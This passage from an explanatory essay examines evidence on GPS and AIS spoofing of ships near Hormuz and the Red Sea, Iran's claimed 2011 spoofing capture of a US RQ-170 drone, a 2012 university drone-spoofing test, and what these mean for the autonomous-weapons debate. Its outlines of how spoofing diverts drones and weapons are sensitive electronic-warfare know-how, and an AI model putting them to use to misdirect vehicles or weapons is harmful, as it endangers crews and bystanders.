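Experts also disagree about who is responsible. Humphreys told Scientific American in March that he is "quite certain" it is Iran (*Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*). A specialist quoted by Lloyd's List thought it more likely that neighbouring countries were responsible and were trying to stop Iranian strikes, which would again make the ships bystanders.

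### Deceived receivers and forged messages

AIS normally broadcasts whatever position the ship's GPS receiver supplies. If someone spoofs the receiver, the ship will broadcast a false position without the crew intending it. But people can also forge AIS messages without spoofing any receiver.

On 22 November 2026, some tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker, the *Khat Shekan*, starting to leave the Gulf. By the next day it seemed to have passed the American blockade, but the signal was probably forged. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) reports that the ship had no registration number or record of earlier voyages, and that analysts doubted it existed. Tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil have also long faked their positions to hide their journeys.

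On a tracking map, a forged position can look just like one from a spoofed receiver. When many unrelated ships jump to the same place at once, spoofed receivers are the likelier explanation, and C4ADS cross-checked its tracks for this shared pattern. One ship's strange track is much weaker evidence. Logs and photographs from on board are stronger evidence than tracks of one ship or many, because they can show what the receiver was reporting and where the ship actually was.

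### Did spoofing cause accidents?

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. Other ships in the Red Sea had reported interference the day before. Within three days, the tracking firm Windward had named spoofing as the likely cause (Schuler, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership’s Grounding Near Jeddah Port*, 2025). Another tracking firm, Pole Star Global, reviewed the data and agreed (Schuler, *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, 2025). The operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the explanation when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, and no official final report appears to have followed.

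The AIS track is good evidence that the ship was broadcasting false positions, but it can't show whether the officers steered by them. Pole Star's expert called the interference "unsophisticated", and a watchful crew has a fair chance of noticing interference of that kind. If the interference did cause the grounding, poor watchkeeping may well have contributed.

The evidence is weaker still for the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn*, which collided off the United Arab Emirates on 17 June 2025. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports that the UAE's energy ministry, on preliminary information, blamed a navigational misjudgement by one of the vessels and drew no link to interference. Frontline, which operates the *Front Eagle*, told Lloyd's List that the collision was unrelated to the conflict and promised a full investigation. But Windward's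 *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* describes sustained interference beforehand, and the French naval centre thought disruption was probably an aggravating factor. Misjudgement and interference could both have contributed, since an officer may misjudge a situation partly because a display is wrong. No final report seems to have settled the cause.

The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025) makes a similar claim about the *Meghna Princess*, which struck a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024. The article bases this claim on Bangladeshi press reports and an AIS track.

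In January 2026 Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation published a study based on a survey of more than 100 specialists and 300 captains (GPS World's *RIN report*). Goward's foundation concluded from it that interference had already caused accidents or been a big factor in them (RNT Foundation's *GNSS Interference in Maritime* (2026)). Shipping Telegraph's *Mapping GNSS interference on shipping from the Black Sea to the Gulf* more cautiously reports that the mainstream media had linked at least two collisions and groundings in 2025 to interference. If those are the *Antonia* and the tankers, the evidence for the link still comes largely from the tracking firms.

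By contrast, an official inquiry did establish how a false position endangered the bulk carrier *Rosco Poplar* in 2022, but there was no attacker. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports the Australian finding that one of the ship's three GPS units failed, probably because of its antenna, and put the wrong position on the charts, radar and AIS. The ship came within 200 metres of a reef.

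Even if spoofing caused every accident blamed on it, most affected ships came through safely. Windward's average for 15 to 18 June 2025 amounts to about 3,900 ship-days of interference, and the tanker collision is the only accident from those days cited in the debate. JMIC's list of security incidents for the first half of March 2026 has 20 entries, all attacks or near misses, though such a list might leave out an ordinary grounding. Traffic through the strait had also fallen from about 138 ships a day to a handful, so there were fewer ships to collide.

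### From ships to weapons

Opponents of autonomous weapons can fairly say that spoofing is cheap and common. The C4ADS report's author bought the parts for a spoofer for less than $350, while suitable equipment once cost tens of thousands. But the spoofing known to be common is mostly obvious, and the yacht test doesn't show that a cheap transmitter on shore could covertly steer a distant target.

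Defenders reply that merchant ships are unusually easy to spoof. Humphreys agrees that their receivers are perhaps 15 years out of date. Some use only one frequency from the American satellites, while a smartphone can use systems from four countries or regions. Better receivers and antennas exist, but refitting old fleets is slow and expensive, and a crew that relies on unapproved equipment may lose its insurance cover. A new weapon need not have these problems. However, in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026), Humphreys makes the same complaint about the receivers built into aircraft, so aviation also relies on old technology. Governments also seem to think spoofing works against some weapons. Israel used it extensively in 2024 to defend against Iranian and Hezbollah missiles, according to Scientific American.

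A ship's crew is another safeguard that an autonomous weapon would lack. Humphreys says experienced sailors know their equipment is compromised when it shows them circling on land, and can fall back on binoculars, radar and the shoreline. He worries more about the false AIS positions of other ships, which leave a captain unsure where hundreds of vessels are in a narrow strait. But Ivana-Maria Carrioni-Burnett, a former Royal Navy navigator who chairs the Royal Institute of Navigation's maritime group, told Coast FM in *Jamming of ship navigation systems poses 'real risk to life', experts warn* that traditional techniques can't overcome interference when so much equipment has GPS built in. Crews also miss obvious signs. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket after its GPS antenna cable came loose. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the position error had grown to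 31 kilometres, but the crew trusted the display even when an expected buoy never appeared.

Software can detect crude spoofing without a person's help, for example by rejecting a position that jumps 25 nautical miles or puts the antenna under water. Responding to it is harder, because a weapon without a crew needs another way to find its position. In a US military exercise in the Mojave Desert, Zak Kassas's laboratory at Ohio State University used mobile phone signals to navigate a ground vehicle for nearly five kilometres while GPS was jammed, with an error of a couple of metres. A weapon with no such backup could be designed to break off its attack.

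Covert spoofing would be more dangerous because the weapon's software might detect nothing wrong. A false position would not by itself make a weapon mistake a civilian object for a target. A Harpy would still home in on radars, but it might search for them in the wrong place. This matters because operators may rely on a geographical boundary to keep a weapon away from civilians or friendly forces. The Russian spoofers appear to exploit such boundaries in commercial drones by making a drone register that it is inside a forbidden area when it is not. A spoofed weapon could instead leave its permitted area while its receiver still showed it inside.

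## Did Iran capture a US drone in 2011 by GPS spoofing?

Iran obtained an American RQ-170, an unarmed, remotely piloted spy aircraft, in December 2011, but probably not in the way it described. The detailed claim that Iran took over the aircraft with false GPS signals comes from one anonymous engineer. The American denials, many of them also anonymous, came without supporting evidence. Of the three sets of incidents, this one has the weakest evidence, but it would be the most serious if the claim were true, because Iran would have covertly steered an enemy's military aircraft to a place of its choosing. Most spoofed ships, by contrast, seem to have been bystanders, and their false positions were usually obvious.

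### What both sides accept

On 4 December 2011 Iranian media reported that the armed forces had brought down an American drone. NATO's force in Afghanistan said that operators had "lost control" of a drone and had been trying to determine its status, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). NATO placed the loss over western Afghanistan. US officials soon admitted that the aircraft was on a CIA mission, as Martinez reported in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran* (2011), and a person familiar with the matter confirmed that it had been spying on Iran (International Business Times). That mission explains how the drone could have come down 225 kilometres inside Iran without being lured there from Afghanistan.

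Iran showed the aircraft on television on 8 December. Its left wing was dented, and anti-American banners hid the undercarriage. Some US officials suspected it was a model, partly because American imagery indicated that the real drone had not landed intact (Eurasia Review's *When Americans Struggle To Close Plausibility Gap With Iran*). Officials later confirmed to the Associated Press that Iran had the drone, or at least "large pieces of one". Nobody now disputes that Iran obtained it, but its condition on landing is less certain than the television pictures suggest.

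Iran's account also changed. The Fars news agency first said that air defence and electronic warfare units had managed to "identify and shoot down" the drone (Iran Times), but Iran later said it had taken control of the drone electronically. The first account is hard to reconcile with a nearly intact airframe.

### The engineer's story and the American reply

The fullest version of the claim appeared on 15 December in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. The engineer described four steps:

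1. Iranian specialists jammed the radio link between the drone and its operators.
2. Without the link, the drone switched to autopilot and used GPS to find its way home.
3. The specialists fed it false positions, so that a site near Kashmar, in north-eastern Iran, registered as its base in Afghanistan.
4. The drone landed there by itself.

The engineer said that nobody had to break into the control signals and that Iran had worked out the method by studying simpler American drones it had captured or shot down. An Iranian general had told Fars in September 2011, before the capture, that Iran could feed false data to a guided missile and change its destination, which gives the engineer's account a little support. But the engineer belonged to a team that examined the drone afterwards, so he may have been repeating what others had told him about the capture.

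A senior US military official told ABC News that there was no sign of jamming or a cyber attack, and that the military regarded the aircraft as "strictly a malfunctioning drone" (ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011)). Another told the Associated Press that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it". Neither said what had failed. One reason officials gave was that the drone was programmed to return to base if it lost its link (Dawn (2011)). It didn't return, so on this reasoning something on board must have broken. This is a fair argument against jamming the link alone, but a weak one against the engineer's story, in which the return routine worked but took the drone to the wrong place.

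### Three explanations

Full spoofing explains the intact airframe well, because the autopilot would have been making a normal landing. The reported damage to the underside is harder to explain. The engineer said it happened because the altitudes of the landing site and the home base differed by a few metres. Todd Humphreys, who later ran the yacht test, called this "nonsense" (UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran's GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*). He argued that if Iran could set the false position so precisely, it could have set the altitude too.

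Humphreys's objection may be too strong. A drone can take its height from an altimeter instead of GPS, as the one in his 2012 test did, and a spoofer cannot change an altimeter's reading. An error of a few metres would then be natural. But The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) points out that the site would also have needed a matching runway heading and no obstacles on the approach. It adds that an RQ-170 without a link circles until the link returns or the fuel runs out, and does not land at its base. That conflicts with the engineer's last step, though not necessarily with the officials' statement that the drone would go back to base.

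A second possibility is that Iran jammed the link and the automatic recovery then failed. John Pescatore, a former analyst at the US National Security Agency, thought that both this and a simple failure of command and control were more likely than spoofing (TechCentral.ie's *Spy drone GPS spoofing claims doubted by security analysts* (2011)). On this account the drone flew on until it ran out of fuel or came down for some other reason, and Iran was lucky in how it landed. One would expect a scraped underside on an aircraft that glided down without lowering its wheels. The theory doesn't explain why the recovery routine failed just when Iran was jamming, unless the jamming also affected the routine.

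A malfunction alone would probably have left a similar wreck. The official who spoke to ABC News said that the drone might be largely intact "depending on the glide path". The security specialist Schneier (2011), in *Iranians Capture U.S. Drone*, found the American account unconvincing because it required several fail-safes to have failed and the aircraft did not appear to have crashed. However, a single fault could have defeated several fail-safes. The RQ-170 has one engine, and if that stopped, or if the aircraft lost electrical power, no return routine could have brought it home. It is harder to explain how the fault was serious enough to prevent a return but mild enough to allow a gentle descent.

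Clear photographs of the landing gear might have helped show what happened, since a drone completing its normal landing should have had its wheels down, but Iran covered that part. Based on public evidence, a malfunction is the explanation that needs the fewest assumptions, and jamming followed by a failed recovery is also credible. Full spoofing requires assuming that Iran overcame several further obstacles.

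### Could Iran have deceived this drone?

The RQ-170 probably used the encrypted military GPS signal. John Pike, a satellite expert, told Wired that if Iranians could break such encryption, they "would be breaking into banks". But Richard Langley, a GPS specialist at the University of New Brunswick, said Iran could have jammed the military signal in the hope that the receiver would fall back on the civilian one, which is easy to imitate.

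GPS satellites at the time broadcast the military signal on two frequencies and the civilian signal on one of them. Iran would therefore have had to jam the military signal on both frequencies while keeping its own fake civilian signal readable on the shared one. The spoofing would also have worked only if the RQ-170's receiver accepted the civilian signal after losing the military one, and nobody has shown that it would. Humphreys added that drones carry their GPS antennas on top, facing away from transmitters on the ground, and that some antennas can cancel out a hostile signal.

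Other specialists were less dismissive. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare officer, told The Christian Science Monitor that even modern military GPS was "very susceptible" to manipulation. James Lewis of the Centre for Strategic and International Studies thought Russia might have helped. The Associated Press described a warning, in an apparent US Air Force advisory report from April 2011, that an unsophisticated enemy could build simple GPS jammers that would work over a limited area. This warning makes the jamming in the engineer's story more believable but does little to support the claim of spoofing.

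Inertial navigation is a bigger obstacle. An inertial system calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations and turns, starting from a known point. It receives no radio signals, so nobody can jam or spoof it. But its small errors add up over time, so aircraft usually combine it with GPS. Some American engineers said after the capture that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by its inertial system.

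By a rough calculation, spoofing would have made the drone's GPS position diverge from its inertial position much faster than normal drift could explain. Kashmar is about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border, so by the time the drone landed, its false position had to be at least that far from its true one. If Iran had built up the error over three hours, the false position would have had to drift by 75 kilometres an hour, while a good aircraft inertial system drifts by roughly two. Spoofing could therefore have worked only if the autopilot followed GPS despite the mismatch. That is possible, but it would have been a strange design choice for an aircraft that flies over countries with jammers.

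Iran would also have had to track the drone closely to keep the false signals believable, as with a distant ship. The RQ-170 is designed to be hard to track by radar. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former US government lawyer, doubted the engineer's story but thought it "intensely interesting" whether and how Iran might have spotted the drone (Goldsmith (2011), in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*).

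### The University of Texas test

In 2012 Humphreys's laboratory tried the second half of the engineer's method on a civilian drone. The manufacturer said Iran's claim was one motive for the project (Unmanned Systems Technology, *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests*, 2012). The main test took place on 19 June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012).

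The target was a Hornet Mini, an unmanned helicopter of a kind police forces use, weighing about ten pounds. The team did not modify the drone's equipment. The drone hovered about 60 feet above the ground while the spoofer transmitted from a hilltop 620 metres away. The team aligned the false signals with the real ones to within a few metres at the drone's antenna, and the receiver immediately switched to the false signals. The autopilot then steered to correct a drift that was not happening, much as the yacht's captain would a year later. In the last three demonstrations, the false signals made the drone appear to be rising, so it dropped towards the ground. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

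The Hornet Mini's drop shows how much the effect of spoofing depends on a drone's design. The drone ignored GPS height and used its altimeter, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next position, which let the attackers push it down. Someone who knew only that the drone had an altimeter might have thought it safe from this attack.

The university called the test the first unequivocal demonstration that an outsider could commandeer a drone by GPS spoofing (University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012)). It did not say that the test confirmed Iran's account, which Shepard and colleagues called "highly questionable". Their drone had a civilian receiver, so they did not have to overcome encryption, and it was hovering in plain view at a known spot. The team achieved only short-term control.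 They wrote that making a drone crash is easy but steering it precisely is not, because the attacker must know its true position to within metres, model how its autopilot reacts and estimate where it is trying to go. Landing the US drone 225 kilometres from the border would have required all of that for much longer, against an aircraft built to avoid detection.

The test does show that spoofing could have moved the RQ-170 if the drone had fallen back on civilian GPS and accepted the false signals. The team estimated that more than 100 university researchers around the world could build a comparable spoofer from scratch within a year, so Iran could probably have built one too. Whether the RQ-170 would have accepted the signals is uncertain.

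### What has come out since

Neither government has published evidence that would show whether Iran spoofed the drone's GPS, such as the drone's flight data or the Iranian unit's recordings. In 2013 Iran broadcast video that it said came from the drone's memory. David Deptula, a retired American general, said on television that there had been a problem with the aircraft. The National Interest's *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?* mentions at least one US official who said that Iran's account might not be entirely inaccurate. The official could have meant anything from full spoofing to a jammed link.

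Iran's later copies don't help establish how the drone came down either. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that appeared to derive from the captured aircraft, according to aviation experts and Israeli officials (Morris and Eglash, 2018). That is good evidence that Iran had studied an RQ-170, but Iran could have done so however it brought down or recovered the drone. A full American account seems unlikely soon, because the Air Force still flies the RQ-170 and rarely gives details of its activities, as Trevithick noted in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award* (2026).

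Iran has made similar claims since, and its record is mixed. In 2019 a Revolutionary Guard commander said his forces had taken control of seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* matched the published video to real places in Iraq and judged it genuine, but found no evidence in it that Iran had controlled a drone rather than watched its video feed. Watching a feed is far easier, and militants in Iraq had done it years earlier with a $26 program because the feeds were unencrypted.

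In the current war, Iran has repeatedly claimed to have captured American MQM-170 drones intact near the Strait of Hormuz by interfering with their guidance. US Central Command called one such claim false, and Iran gave no technical details that outsiders could check (Libertad Digital's *Irán dice que ha capturado un dron estadounidense MQM-170 cerca de Ormuz* (2026)). On 16 November Iran claimed its fourth MQM-170 and its eighth drone in all (Bahtic (2026), in *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz*), and by 6 December it claimed ten drones (Press TV's *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026)). The MQM-170 is a cheap aircraft used mainly as a practice target, so even a confirmed capture would be weak evidence that the same method could have worked on an RQ-170. When Iran captured a US underwater drone in September, Central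 Command gave the familiar explanation that it had "malfunctioned" (Kalra (2026), in *U.S. Central Command Says American Drone Captured by Iran ‘Malfunctioned’*).

The war in Ukraine offers much better evidence that interference can defeat guided weapons. In May 2024 The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Under Russian jamming, the share of shells hitting their targets had fallen below 10%, and Ukraine had stopped using them. Excalibur also has inertial guidance, which can't be jammed, so having such a backup doesn't always keep a weapon accurate enough.

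Ukraine uses interference too. On 26 November 2024 its air force said that Russia had launched 188 drones overnight. It said it had shot down 76 and lost track of about 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five had flown on to Belarus, Russia's ally. "Lost track" could mean jamming, spoofing or an ordinary fault. Still, the evidence that large numbers of weapons go astray under interference is much firmer than anything known about the RQ-170.

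### Could an enemy turn a weapon around?

Opponents of autonomous weapons cite the RQ-170 to argue that an enemy could take over a weapon and use it against its owner. Even by the engineer's account, Iran only made the drone miscalculate its position and did not gain access to its controls. This method would not have let Iran aim or fire missiles if the drone had carried them.

A false position can still redirect a weapon that flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there. If the false position were ten kilometres west of the true one, the weapon would strike ten kilometres east of its target. A weapon that recognises its target with a camera or radar sensor would be harder to redirect at a chosen victim, because the attacker would have to bring it near something its sensor would identify as a target.

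Even without Iran's claim, the evidence from Ukraine is enough to show that an enemy can make guided weapons miss or wander, and a stray weapon with a live warhead may kill someone neither side meant to hit. The argument that an enemy can also bring down a well-protected military aircraft at a place it chooses relies heavily on the RQ-170. Without that incident, the best evidence for this stronger claim is the spoofing of a small civilian helicopter by a transmitter 620 metres away.

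### Is more autonomy the remedy?

Defenders of autonomous weapons draw nearly the opposite lesson. A remotely piloted aircraft needs its radio link, which an enemy can jam. According to the engineer, jamming forces the drone onto autopilot, and "this is where the bird loses its brain". An aircraft would give the enemy less to attack if it could continue its mission without a link and navigate without GPS, for example by comparing the ground below with stored images or by steering by the stars.

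This argument hardly depends on Iran's claim, since it works just as well if Iran only jammed the link. Goldsmith, who doubted the engineer's account, made the underlying point that American drones had seemed so powerful partly because they had not yet faced enemies skilled at attacking their communications and navigation. If the cause was a malfunction, the incident still supports a better recovery routine, though more software would not have helped if the engine had failed.

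The war in Ukraine again provides stronger support. In a 2025 CSIS report on Ukraine's use of AI in drones, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. With many of these drones, an operator still picks the target on a screen, but the drone flies the last stretch alone, so jamming near the target matters much less.

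The defenders' argument is also weak here, because navigating without GPS is separate from having the authority to choose a target. An RQ-170 with perfect onboard navigation would have flown home without needing permission to attack anything. To justify a weapon that selects its own targets when its link is jammed, defenders must also argue that the mission is worth continuing when nobody can approve a shot. Sometimes it may be, for instance when the targets are the air defences doing the jamming. In other cases the weapon could abandon the mission, which would leave the decision to fire with a human.

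More autonomy also changes what an enemy has to deceive. A drone that steers by camera can ignore false GPS signals, but it may get lost in smoke, in darkness or over featureless water. If it also chooses targets by camera, it might fire on a decoy, and if its communications link were down, no operator would see the image in time to stop it.
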